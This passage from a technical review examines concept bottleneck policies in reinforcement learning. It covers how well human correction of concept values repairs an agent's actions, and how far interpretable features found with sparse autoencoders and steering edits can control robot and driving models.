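DoorKey would suit an occlusion test. Suppose its bottleneck includes the concept "key present", meaning that the key is still on the floor. The door is always closed while the key is there, so the concept predictor could rely on the door alone and be wrong only in the few frames after the agent picks up the key and before it opens the door. In those frames, the policy might send the agent to look for a key it already has.

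The test would have four steps:

1. Let the trained policy play, and save frames in which the key is on the floor and g reports it.
2. Redraw each frame without the key. Make two more copies, one with the door hidden and one with an equally large change to an empty piece of floor.
3. Run g on all the versions and compare the values of "key present".
4. Add a key to frames that have none, and check that the value rises.

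If the value falls from 0.98 to 0.05 without the key and stays near 0.98 in the other copies, the concept is well grounded. If it stays at 0.95 without the key but falls to 0.10 when the door is hidden, g has learned to detect the door. Redrawing the scene in the simulator is better than covering the key with a black square, because an unfamiliar square could change the value by itself.

If a policy receives several frames, the key has to be removed from all of them. A policy with memory may also correctly retain information about a key that has gone out of view, so the designer has to decide whether the concept means "the key is visible" or "the key exists".

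For a quantity such as the ball's height, moving the ball works better than hiding it, because hiding it leaves no correct answer to compare the estimate with. If the ball moves up 20 pixels and everything else stays in place, the estimated height should rise by 20 pixels.

Nobody appears to have published this kind of test for a concept-based policy, though one could easily be in an appendix. When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent in Pong, they measured the agents' scores but not the concept values. In *Prism*, replacing a state's concept with another changed the Go agent's move in 69.4% of cases. This shows that the concept affects the action, but not that the concept is determined by the board position it names.

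For policies, the usual evidence is how accurately they predict concepts. The thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 91.9% on simulated robot tasks, for concepts such as whether a bowl is present or the robot has grasped something. But if the same objects always appear together, a network could reach high accuracy by recognising the scene rather than the part of the image each concept names.

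In *CDE*, the predicted mask determines whether the object counts as visible, so the visibility value is tied to a place in the image. But the network could learn to predict a door-handle mask wherever a microwave appears, even if the handle is missing. One could test this by removing the handle from the simulated scene and checking whether the mask disappears.

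## Does correcting a concept correct the action?

Correcting a concept often corrects the action in simulated tests, where a program knows every true value and supplies it instantly. A human supervisor doesn't know every value and needs time to enter corrections. Experiments with classifiers show that correcting only some of the wrong concepts can make the output worse than correcting none.

### What a correction needs

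Suppose the agent in DoorKey stands to the left of an open door, but g reports that the door is closed. A correction then works like this:

1. The agent receives a frame, and g computes all twelve concept values.
2. Before the agent acts, a person compares the values with the scene and notices that "door open" is wrong.
3. The person changes that value to "yes" and leaves the other eleven alone.
4. f runs again on the edited list and should now choose to walk through the door.
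5. The agent acts and receives the next frame. g may repeat its mistake, because the correction didn't change g.

For correcting a concept to correct the action, the person has to know the concept's correct value, which is easy for a door and hard for a paddle's jerk. The value also has to mean the same thing in f as it does to the person. It may not if f relies on leaked information, such as the ball's speed in the earlier example. Finally, the correction has to reach the agent before it acts.

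Changing one value can also produce a contradictory description. DoorKey's concept list includes whether the agent can move right, and if g misclassifies an open door as closed, it will probably get this concept wrong too. If the person corrects only "door open", f receives an open door and a blocked path, a combination that may never have appeared in its training data. Still, Ye and colleagues show two situations in DoorKey where changing "door open" alone changed the agent's next action.

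### Repairing artificial errors

Ye and colleagues also tested corrections over whole games, using trained LICORICE policies whose concept values they had corrupted. In PixelCartPole, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every value. In three games with categorical concepts, they changed each value at random with a probability of 0.2. A program then restored the true value of each concept on its own to measure how much the reward improved, and afterward restored the concepts cumulatively, starting with the most helpful. The noise lowered the reward considerably, and the reward rose again as the program restored more concepts.

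This is a lot of noise. In DoorKey, changing each of the twelve concepts with a probability of 0.2 leaves all of them correct in only about 7% of frames. In PixelCartPole, the noise probably affects some concepts much more than others. The cart's position ranges from −2.4 to 2.4, so an error of 0.2 is small. But the run ends when the pole tilts by 0.21 radians, so an error of 0.2 in the simulator's units can make an upright pole look as if it has nearly fallen. Which concept is most useful to correct may therefore depend partly on the units.

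The test shows that f can use true concept values, so its good play doesn't depend entirely on quirks in g's estimates. But these errors are unusually easy to repair, because the noise is unrelated to the scene and removing it gives f inputs much like those it trained on. A real concept predictor's errors tend to depend on the scene, such as when two boxers overlap, and f may have learned to compensate for them. Correcting the value could then make f overcompensate.

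The program also had the true value of every concept in every frame, and it had found the best order for the corrections by trying each one in the game. A supervisor would have to guess which concept to check first.

The errors in Zabounidis and colleagues' experiment with tag-playing robots were more realistic, since they arose when the policy moved from the simulator to real hardware. Correcting every concept greatly increased wins for the model with a strict bottleneck but didn't help the model with a side channel. But the robots received coordinates, not images, so the result doesn't show how well corrections repair mistakes in reading an image.

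### Correcting half of the concepts

Raman and colleagues tested policies that act from images, using a program to correct only a random half of the concepts and leave the rest as predicted. They compared policies whose concepts came from DRS, their selection method, with those whose concepts came from simpler methods.

The researchers had to weaken the MiniGrid, Pong and Boxing models for this test. They trained the concept predictors for one pass through the data instead of 25 and shortened the training of the policies. They didn't weaken the CartPole models.

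After correction, the DRS policies scored higher than the alternatives by 40% in CartPole, 87% in MiniGrid, 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing. These figures don't show how much the corrections helped, because they compare corrected policies with each other and DRS was already ahead before correction.

A separate CartPole experiment shows the effect of correction itself more clearly. Correcting half of the concepts raised the DRS policy's reward by 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%. The first gain may be small because many corrections replace a value that was already right. The CartPole predictors were at least 95% accurate for every concept except the velocities, so correcting any one of those other concepts would change nothing in at least 19 frames out of 20.

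f may also have learned to give little weight to concepts that were often wrong in training. If so, correcting an unreliable velocity value would have little effect on the push, even though a policy trained on accurate velocities would use it. A related problem affected DRS-log, the variant that takes the predictors' accuracy into account. Raman and colleagues note that it can do worse under correction because it chose concepts to suit the original accuracies.

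They also prove that a list of concepts with a smaller abstraction error does at least as well as one with a larger error at every level of correction. However, the proof comes close to assuming this conclusion, because it assumes that a smaller error gives a better policy when all concepts are accurate and that the ranking of two lists doesn't depend on accuracy.

### Switching unlabelled concepts on and off

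People can correct a concept only if they know what it means, which is a problem for methods that discover their own concepts. In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduce one such method, ELV, and test it mainly on battles in the video game StarCraft II, where a separate agent controls each unit and sees only that unit's surroundings. The agents receive structured information about themselves, their teammates and their enemies instead of pixels.

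Each agent has 16 concept slots. A slot has one list of numbers for "present", c⁺, and another for "absent", c⁻, and the network mixes them according to a probability p:

c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

The agent uses these mixtures to estimate the value of its possible actions. Training uses no concept labels, but part of the objective trains the network to reconstruct each agent's observation from its slots, which encourages the slots to retain information about the scene.

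The slots get their names after training. Sun and colleagues measure how strongly each slot affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as the information about the first enemy. A matching procedure then assigns a different slot to each part so that the total effect is as large as possible. In a battle of three units against five, this named 11 slots and left five unnamed.

One experiment tested whether the slots matter by forcing p to 0 or 1 in one slot at a time. The unmodified policy won every battle.

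| Name of the slot | Win rate with p = 0 | Win rate with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Self-state | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Movement direction | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Enemy 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Enemy 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Last action | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Enemy 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Enemy 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Unit type | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Teammate 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Teammate 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each win rate comes from 10 battles with a single trained model, so 0.90 means one defeat, which could easily be chance. The drops to 0.30 or below are too large to be chance, so several slots clearly influence what the agents do.

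The experiment doesn't show that the names are right. The matching procedure assigns a slot to every part of the observation, even if that slot responds only weakly to it or equally to several parts. Forcing a slot off also removes everything the slot contains, including anything its name doesn't cover. If the slot called "enemy 3" also encoded when to retreat, the agents would lose in the same way.

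It also doesn't test correction. "Self-state" and "movement direction" are topics and can't be true or false, so neither 0 nor 1 is the correct value. Holding a slot at one value throughout a battle may also give the policy inputs unlike any in its training, which alone could cause defeats.

A better test of the name "enemy 1" would be to force the slot off and check whether the agents ignore that enemy in particular. Sun and colleagues do provide some evidence that the slot responds to the enemy. In one battle, the slot's activation fell as the first enemy moved away from the agent, rose when it came near, and dropped sharply when it died. This supports the name, but a slot that tracked whichever enemy was nearest could have behaved similarly in a single battle.

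### When a correct value makes the output worse

Even when concepts are well defined, correcting one value can mislead f if related values are still wrong. In Boxing, for example, f can infer movement only by comparing the boxers' coordinates in two consecutive frames. Suppose g places the opponent 10 pixels too far to the right in both frames, so the implied movement is still right. If a supervisor corrects only the later frame, the opponent seems to jump 10 pixels to the left, and f may respond to a movement that never happened. Correcting both frames would prevent this.

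Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in policies. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, measured it in classifiers. Let S be the set of concepts that someone has corrected, and ĉ^(S) the concept values after those corrections. The models also pass unnamed values z to f, which stay the same. The harm of correcting S is the resulting change in the average loss:

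η(S) = E[L(y, f(ĉ^(S), z))] − E[L(y, f(ĉ, z))].

A positive η(S) means the corrections made the predictions worse on average. The harm is partial if S leaves out some concepts.

Corrections can also fail because of the unnamed values. In a bird classifier, for example, one of these values might indicate that g is probably wrong about "curved beak", and f could learn to reverse the beak value in those cases. If a person then corrects the beak value, f reverses the corrected value.

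Espinosa Zarlenga gives two conditions for benign leakage, sufficiency and localization. Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that correcting concepts can still increase the loss by any amount when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. The conditions restrict where the model stores information but not how f's output changes when someone edits part of that information.

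In their experiments on the bird photographs, they trained models with 80 different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in each list in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 concepts lowered the loss in models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss term, which rewards good predictions when all concepts are correct, but raised it in models trained without the term. Even with the term, 91.2% of the orders passed through at least one point where the loss was higher than with no corrections.

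To prevent this, the researchers add a penalty whenever one more correction increases the loss:

L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))],

where ℓ(S) is the loss on one example after correcting the concepts in S, and i is the next concept to correct. Training samples S and i at random. With this penalty, the share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

The high percentages overstate the problem for these models, because any increase in average loss counts as harmful, however small. Without the penalty, the largest harm at any point in the sampled orders averaged 0.0054 over the 80 lists, which is equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct species from 0.500 to 0.497, for example. The harm may be larger on individual photographs, though, and this matters because a supervisor corrects one case at a time.

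Harm was more common when the concept list left out more of the information the task needed. This matters for policies because their concept lists will rarely be complete.

### How to audit corrections

Low harm doesn't necessarily mean that corrections work well, since a model that ignored every correction would have no harm at all. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, therefore measure harm and useful gain separately. For each correction, they calculate the change in loss. Harm H is the average of the increases and useful gain G is the average of the decreases, both taken over all corrections, so that

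loss after correction = loss before correction + H − G.

The table gives two made-up models that start with equally good predictions.

| | Loss before | Harm | Useful gain | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Model B has a fifth of Model A's harm, but Model A makes better predictions after correction. Harm can also look low because a model's uncorrected predictions were poor to begin with, which makes it harder for corrections to worsen them. The audit by Lai and colleagues checks for both effects:

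1. Make the same corrections to the same cases in both models.
2. Report harm, useful gain, and the loss before and after correction.
3. Compare the models from a shared uncorrected prediction, to isolate how they respond to corrections, and then from their own predictions, to see which model is better overall.
4. Rescale how strongly each model responds to corrections so that both cause equal harm on one set of data, then compare them on another.
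5. Judge the results by rules chosen in advance, including how small a difference counts as none.

The audit covered models that classify breast tumours in ultrasound images, using concepts such as the tumour's margin. One training method minimised the average loss over possible corrections, and the other minimised the worst loss. With the same starting prediction, worst-case training reduced harm in all 21 comparisons, but each time it reduced useful gain by more. On one dataset, harm fell by 0.039 and useful gain by 0.073.

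The comparisons reuse the same data and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 separate studies would be. The concept predictors on that dataset were also less accurate than always giving the most common answer. Better predictors might change the result.

Lai and colleagues also repeated the bird experiment with the penalty on harmful corrections. As in the original study, the penalty reduced harm for all 80 lists of concepts. But the loss after partial correction was higher for all 80, by about 0.005 on average, mostly because the uncorrected predictions were already worse. When they held the starting predictions fixed, the model with the penalty kept 8.5% of the harm from single corrections and 9.3% of the useful gain, so it had mostly learned to respond less to corrections.

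The penalty had one advantage over weakening the response of a model trained without it. With the penalty, 45% of correction orders had a harmful point, compared with 61% with the weakened response.

An audit of a policy would also need to check whether corrections improve its actions. On saved frames, one could compare the policy's action before and after correction with that of a strong reference policy. But a corrected action changes the frames that follow, so one would have to run the policy from the same starting situations with and without corrections and compare the returns. Ye et al. and Raman et al. measured the effect on reward, but they didn't separate the runs that corrections improved from those they made worse.

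### How many values would a supervisor have to check?

A supervisor who checked every concept could not keep up in a fast game. Pong has 7 concepts, so an agent making 15 decisions a second would produce 105 values to check each second. At the ten seconds per value assumed earlier for labelling, checking one second of play would take 17.5 minutes. LICORICE's concept predictor gets about 24% of the values in Pong wrong, so roughly 25 of the 105 would need correcting.

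Reaction time is a problem even when a person corrects only one value. If they need a quarter of a second to notice an error and respond, the agent will already have made about four more decisions, and the ball may no longer be where the correction puts it. But a correction such as "the door is open" stays valid until the door changes, so the program could keep it for many steps.

Supervision is more practical when the agent can wait. A grid world can pause after every move. Wen and colleagues' kitchen robot chooses a new skill only after finishing the last one, and each choice involves 11 to 21 yes-or-no concepts. A person could check those in perhaps a minute, but having to check them before every skill would make the robot much less useful.

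An investigator can also correct concepts after the event by taking a recorded frame in which the agent acted badly, entering the true concept values and running f again. If the action improves, g's errors probably caused the problem. If it doesn't, the cause may be f or the list of concepts. In a simulator, the investigator could also restart the game from that frame to see whether the new action leads to a better result.

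### Asking for help only when the model is uncertain

The program could instead ask for help only with values that g is unsure about. Verghese and colleagues mention classifiers that can pass individual concepts to an expert. In a policy, the program could use g's probabilities to decide when to ask. For quantities such as the pole's angle, where g gives only an estimate with no probability, it could use the disagreement between several concept predictors, as LICORICE already does to choose frames for labelling.

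The threshold would have to be very strict. A supervisor who can answer one question every ten seconds can check only one of the 1,050 values that Pong produces in that time. At LICORICE's error rate, about 250 of those values would be wrong.

Many of those errors don't affect the action, so the program should also check whether an answer would change it. It could replace each uncertain value with the next most likely one and run f again. If the paddle moves up either way, it doesn't need to ask. In LICORICE, f has only two small layers, so trying one alternative for each of the seven concepts would take very little computing. Estimated Q-values could then show which remaining questions matter most for the return. Checking one concept at a time would miss cases such as the two frames in Boxing, where several values need to change together.

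No published experiment seems to have tested this kind of selective correction in a policy that learned from images. The method's main weakness is that g can be confident in a wrong value, for example if it infers the ball's height in Pong from the opponent's paddle. The program might then never query the ball's height. Checking a small random sample of the confident values as well would at least show how often this happens.

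## Can concepts be found in large robot and driving policies trained without them?

They can, to some extent. Researchers have found features in trained robot and driving policies that match concepts a person can name, and changing some of these features changes how the policy acts. The evidence is much weaker that a single feature represents the concept it is named after, or that editing it changes only that concept.

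The main reason to search a finished policy for concepts is to avoid the work of rebuilding it around a bottleneck. A large robot policy has billions of parameters and learns many tasks from recorded demonstrations. To rebuild one, a designer would have to write a concept list that covers every task, label the recordings and train the model again. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, add that robot data is expensive to collect and that the open datasets are small compared with those for language.

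### From a picture to a movement

Most of the robot policies in these studies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA begins as a vision-language model and then learns to imitate recorded robot movements. The camera image and the instruction enter the network as a sequence of tokens, each represented by a long list of numbers. Each layer updates these numbers by adding to them, and the last layer's output determines the robot's movement.

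OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, produces movements much as a language model produces words. Some rarely used tokens in its vocabulary have been repurposed to represent numbers. At each step, the model outputs seven of these tokens: three to shift the robot's hand, three to rotate it, and one for the gripper. Each token represents one of 256 values. The robot carries out the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process repeats.

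π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, splits the work between two networks. A vision-language model called PaliGemma processes the images and the instruction. A second network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it in ten passes into a sequence of 50 movements, using what PaliGemma computed. Inside the action expert, 1,024 numbers represent each of the 50 movements at every layer. Nothing in the training tells the network which of them should stand for a bowl or a drawer.

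### Concepts from examples and from words

The concept activation vector, which Kim and colleagues introduced for classifiers, is the oldest of the methods used here. In a robot policy, it could measure, for example, how sensitive the hand's upward movement is to the concept "open drawer". *BaTCAVe* (2024) applied this idea to robots' decisions and added an estimate of how uncertain each explanation is. The method needs only a modest number of examples per concept, but the analyst has to think of the concept first.

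Häon and colleagues used a method that needs no examples. Each layer of a VLA contains a feed-forward block, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed lists of numbers called value vectors:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the i-th value vector and the weight fᵢ(x) depends on the input. A value vector has the same length as the lists that the model's last step converts into scores for words. The researchers therefore applied that step to each value vector directly and looked at which words scored highest. For one vector in a robot policy, the top words included "tough", "strength", "toughest" and "strong".

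Researchers sampled ten value vectors per layer from PaliGemma and from a vision-language-action model (VLA) built on it, and counted a vector as meaningful if at least 4 of its top 30 words followed a common pattern. Meaningful vectors were about equally common in both models, although the VLA had learned to output only movements. The threshold is lenient, and a vector associated with the word "slow" may not slow the robot down. Testing that requires changing the vector and observing how the robot moves.

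### Making a robot arm lower or slower

Häon and colleagues steered a policy by setting the weights of a chosen group of value vectors to a fixed number α, leaving all other weights unchanged. In simulation, they compared groups related to "fast" and "slow" in OpenVLA on ten household tasks, with ten runs each. The robot's hand moved on average 28% further with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones, and 149% further in the most extreme setting. These figures compare two edited policies, so they don't show how far either departed from normal behaviour. They also don't show whether the robot still completed its tasks.

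The tests on a real arm used π0-FAST, a related 3-billion-parameter model. Häon and colleagues trained it on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket. The arm carried the penguin low in a third of them, at medium height in a third and high in a third, but the instruction was always the same. They then searched the top ten words of every value vector for "low", chose the six vectors in which it occurred most often, and set their weights to 10. They did the same for "high".

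Over ten runs per condition, the "low" edit produced the lowest paths. Six random vectors made little difference, and adding the word "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than the edit. The "high" edit had almost no effect. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy's normal path may already count as high.

A second test used a toy seal and demonstrations at three speeds. Again, there was an effect for "slow" and almost none for "fast". However, the robot carried out only the unedited movements. The researchers computed what the edited policy would have done at each moment and compared the step sizes. This comparison doesn't establish that the edited policy would have completed the task more slowly, because slower movements would have given the policy different images.

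The vectors also match their labels imperfectly. In the "low" group, one vector's top words mix "low" and "high", and another's include "medium". One of the "high" vectors has "low" among its top words. Such vectors might represent height in general, or words that occur in similar sentences. For "slow", the search terms were "slow" and "safe", so the effect can't be attributed to either word alone.

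A later attempt to use the method for colours failed. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to move a real arm towards a cluster of red or yellow chips. They gave it the neutral instruction "Approach the chips" and amplified six vectors associated with words for red or for yellow. The arm's bias towards a colour varied from run to run and overlapped with the results for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better than amplifying the vectors, perhaps because the wording was familiar from training. The word "low", by contrast, had never appeared in the penguin demonstrations.

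### Sparse autoencoders in a policy

A single value vector can mix several meanings. Sparse autoencoders try to separate them by rewriting the activations h as a few active features z from a large set:

z = TopK(W_e (h − b)), ĥ = W_d z + b.

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W_e and W_d to make the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) uses k = 64, as do Jin and colleagues, so about 64 features are active for each token.

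It makes sense to check that the reconstruction preserves the policy's behaviour before interpreting the features. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with reconstructions that explained at least 91% of the variance, its success rate fell from 68% to about zero at three of the four layers they tested and to 35% at the last one. OpenVLA chooses among 256 fixed values, so a slight error can tip it into the next value, and these mistakes add up over the run. π0.5, which outputs continuous numbers, kept a success rate above 95% in the same test.

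Grant and colleagues found that another design choice matters just as much. A policy that plans many movements at once has a separate list of activations for each movement, and an autoencoder can process these lists one by one or process their average. The table shows success rates on simulated household tasks from LIBERO, a widely used robot benchmark, with each type of autoencoder in place. Besides π0.5, the table covers OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs, and three other VLAs.

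| Model | Unmodified | Processed one by one | Averaged first |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 90% | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95% | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 95% | 51% | 80% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 67% | 66% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 84% | 80% | 83% |

Averaging destroys π0.5's behaviour, presumably because reaching for an object and releasing it need different activations, but X-VLA does better with averaging. A method that works for one policy can therefore fail for another, and reconstruction error is a poor predictor of such failures.

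When researchers edit a feature, they can avoid most of this damage by adding only the change to the original activations. If z′ is the edited list of features and Dec is the decoder, which turns features back into activations, then

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z).

Changing a feature's value from 2 to 0 subtracts twice that feature's direction from h. The part of h that the autoencoder failed to capture stays the same.

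### Replaying a whole task

Grant and colleagues made a much larger edit to π0.5. They let the policy complete one task, such as putting a bowl on a stove, and recorded the activations in two late layers of the action expert. Then they gave it another task in another scene and replaced those layers' activations with the recorded ones at every step. By their measure, the arm followed the first task's movement in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The policy completed the new task in only 2.6%.

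An episode counts as following the first task's movements if the edited movements point more in their direction than in that of the second task's movements, which is a loose criterion. In a smaller experiment with the same edit, the average cosine similarity was 0.55 to the recorded run and 0.15 to the other task, where 1 means identical directions. In 87% of 338 episodes, the whole path was closer to the recorded task. Random activations of the same size gave about 50%, so the effect isn't due to disturbance alone.

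The other models followed the recording less consistently. The share was 52% for SmolVLA and 57% for GR00T. X-VLA reached 99.8%, but only after the researchers excluded cases in which the two similarities were nearly equal. Its share was 53% when they included those cases and used a measure based on the hand's velocity.

This is strong evidence that late activations in π0.5 control the movement, but weak evidence about any named concept. The edit replaces 50 lists of 1,024 numbers in each of two layers, or about 100,000 numbers. Those numbers contain whatever the policy had computed about the first task, including the object, its location and the movement. The equivalent in a concept bottleneck would be to replace all the concept values with those from another frame. The action predictor would then output the other frame's action even if every concept had the wrong name.

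Grant and colleagues also conclude that the policy has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates. They repeated the experiment on a real arm and moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after making the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper there, on another block or on air. But the recording was made with the object in the old position, so any policy that had located the object correctly would be expected to do the same. Without the edit, the same policy went to the object's new position. Tests that move objects without changing the activations are better evidence. Grant and colleagues cite one in which π0.5's success rate in simulation fell from above 90% to between 8% and 38%.

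A smaller edit by the same group comes closer to isolating a concept. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, and π0.5 completed the chosen task in only 12 of 150 runs. They then computed the average difference between PaliGemma's activations with the true instruction and with the filler, and added this single direction at the positions of the instruction. The policy completed the task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 6 for a random direction of the same size and 2 for another task's direction.

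That direction seems to represent the goal, or at least enough of it to select a task. A direction built from 32 autoencoder features also worked at a different layer, giving 64 successes compared with 74 for the full direction at that layer. But the researchers computed each direction from runs of the same task in the same scene, and didn't test whether it could override a conflicting instruction. A goal such as "put the bowl on the stove" is also a whole task, and finding separate directions for the bowl and the stove would take further work.

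### Removing one feature at a time

To name single features, Grant and colleagues compared tasks that involve a concept with tasks that don't. The score of feature f is

score = d_f × freq_f,

where d_f is the difference in its average activation between the two groups of tasks, divided by the standard deviation, and freq_f is how often the feature is among the active ones. They found features for 79 concepts, covering movements, objects and spatial relations. In one set of ten tasks, the best feature for "open" was active in exactly the two tasks that involve opening something.

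That match may not show that the feature represents opening. Ten tasks form only 45 pairs, and an autoencoder has thousands of features, so some feature may well single out a given pair by chance. The feature might also respond to a piece of furniture or a starting position that the two tasks share. Scoring the features on new tasks that involve opening other things would help rule out both explanations.

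Removing single features had uneven effects. The table gives the share of concept-task pairs in which removal did not change the success rate.

| Model | No effect |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92% |
| X-VLA | 82% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 59% |
| π0.5 | 54% |
| SmolVLA | 28% |

Grant and colleagues take this to mean that several features jointly represent each concept. It could also mean that some features are mislabeled, or that the policy doesn't need the concept for the task. At the other extreme, in most layers of the π0.5 action expert, at least 40% of removals lowered the success rate by 50 points or more. When an edit makes the robot fail completely, it is hard to tell whether the feature represented "bowl" or something required for every movement.

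One comparison suggests that the features that best match a concept aren't the ones that most affect a policy's behavior. On tasks with different objects, removing features chosen for their match with a concept left π0.5's success rate at 93%, while removing features chosen for their correlation with the arm's movement lowered it by 14 points. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that some of the features they identified represent general movements and have no clear meaning.

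### Features that change when the movement changes

Jin and colleagues started from the robot's movement instead of a list of words. Their reasoning was that a robot policy's outputs aren't words, so what the robot does is a better guide to what its features are for. The method has four steps:

1. For each run, a program finds the smallest set of moments such that straight lines between them stay close to the path of the robot's hand. Most runs have four to seven, typically where the hand changes direction.
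2. It groups similar moments from different runs of a task, using the camera images, the state of the arm and how far the run has progressed. A group that occurs in at least half of the runs counts as an event, such as grasping or releasing.
3. It scores every feature by how well its activation around each event fits one of three shapes: a brief peak, a step up or a step down.
4. The researchers set the highest-scoring features to zero, one at a time, and let the policy run.

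The score in step 3 depends on how much a feature's activity changes, so a feature that jumps from 0 to 3 when the gripper closes scores highly, while one that stays at 3 throughout scores zero. Jin and colleagues compared this ranking with one based on average activity during the task, and with randomly chosen features. The table shows average success rates after removing a single feature.

| Place of the edit | No edit | Chosen by events | Chosen by activity | Random |
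|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68% | 49% | 64% | 69% |
| π0.5, PaliGemma, layer 11 | 97% | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 0 | 96% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 17 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 89% |

In OpenVLA, the events helped find features that matter. In PaliGemma, removing one feature had little effect. In the action expert, removing features that were simply very active did at least as much damage as removing those tied to events, so ranking by events had no advantage there.

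The selected features don't seem to be specific to their events either. In OpenVLA, removing a feature lowered success by 17.8 points on the task whose event was used to select it, and by 17.3 points on a different task. Jin and colleagues conclude that many of these features are involved in general steps such as reaching and grasping. A vision-language model supplied short descriptions of OpenVLA's events, but the researchers say the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

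They also tested whether the autoencoder was needed to find influential directions. In the action expert's last layer, weakening a selected feature by 40% reduced success from 99% to 77%. A change of the same size along a principal component, a direction found by a much older and simpler method, reduced it to 79.5%, and one along a random direction reduced it to 89%. The feature was somewhat more disruptive than most of the alternatives, but only slightly more than the principal component. The equivalent edits in OpenVLA had no clear effect.

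### What happens under stronger and weaker edits

Setting a feature to zero is a crude test. Jin and colleagues also multiplied features by a factor α, where 1 means no edit. When they edited features in the action expert, the success rate rose from near zero to normal within a narrow range of α. A slightly stronger edit could therefore make a working robot swing its arm about until time ran out. They limited the range of α on the real robot for safety.

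Milder edits sometimes changed how the robot did a task without making it fail. Multiplying one feature by 1.5 made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on average, and the robot still completed the task in all 30 runs. Editing another feature added 7.2 centimetres to the lift in a different task. The researchers found the first feature in the random sample, not through the events or a name, which is a reason for caution about calling these "lift height" features.

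A follow-up with other autoencoders and new starting positions gave weaker results. Amplifying the best feature by a factor of 1.5 raised the bowl by about 0.9 centimetres, and a factor of 2 raised it by only 0.6. A feature chosen for lifting a milk carton did no better than a random one. Amplifying the bowl feature didn't produce a higher lift when the policy received an unrelated instruction, so the feature could adjust a movement already under way but didn't start one.

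In the experiment with the red and yellow chips, suppressing features in the last layer made the arm stop further from the colour named in the instruction, which is a loss of accuracy. Jin and colleagues leave it to future work to reliably control which colour the arm approaches.

### Concepts in a driving model

One common type of driving model is easier to examine in this way because it proposes many possible paths and scores each one. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, placed a sparse autoencoder just before the scoring step, where one list of numbers summarises the scene and a proposed path. The model scores each path on criteria such as avoiding collisions, staying within the drivable area, obeying traffic lights and making progress. In concept bottleneck terms, the scoring step corresponds to f and everything before it to g, though the concepts do not have names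 yet.

They first tested the autoencoder on the car's speed, acceleration and driving command (left, straight or right), which need no labelling because they are already among the inputs. A good set of features should include some that track these quantities. The score is each quantity's correlation with its best-matching feature, averaged over the quantities. Another test lowers the rating if the features reveal which recording a scene came from, since that suggests memorisation.

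To name a feature, Motzkus and Bernhard look at the scenes in which it is most active or contributes most to the output, and trace it back to regions of the camera image. To connect features with scores, they begin with a quick estimate for all of them,

α_{h,i} = (∂f_h/∂z_i)(z_i − z̄_i),

where f_h is one of the scores, z_i is the value of feature i in the scene and z̄_i is its average over the dataset. This approximates how much the score would change if the feature went back to its average. For the most promising features, they make that replacement and recompute the score. If replacing a feature changes the traffic-light score and no other, the feature is specific to traffic lights.

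The researchers then suppressed features they associated with driving errors. They report that this improved collision avoidance, drivable-area compliance and traffic-light compliance without retraining. The result is attractive because the edits target particular faults, whereas most of the robot edits only showed that a policy could be made to fail.

An improvement in the traffic-light score doesn't prove that the suppressed feature represented traffic lights. The feature might respond to junctions, or to the car ahead braking. Researchers also typically test models of this kind on open-loop benchmarks, where the car's choice doesn't change what the cameras record next. A better choice in a recorded scene is good evidence about that scene, but over a whole drive the edited model's choices would change the situations it faces later.

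### What naming and checking cost

These methods avoid the labelling needed to train a bottleneck, which required 300 to 5,000 labelled frames per game even with LICORICE. An autoencoder needs only recordings of the policy running, and each of Jin and colleagues' autoencoders took a few hours to train on a GPU.

Most of the work comes later, when someone has to name the features. If a person watched recordings for five minutes per feature, an autoencoder with 1,024 features would take 85 hours. Searching for keywords or comparing groups of tasks takes almost no time, but produces names as doubtful as those described above. Vision-language models could do some of the work by describing recurring events. Jin and colleagues' method found 173 of these for OpenVLA, so even at a few cents each the descriptions would cost very little, but they would not provide the feature names a supervisor would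 need.

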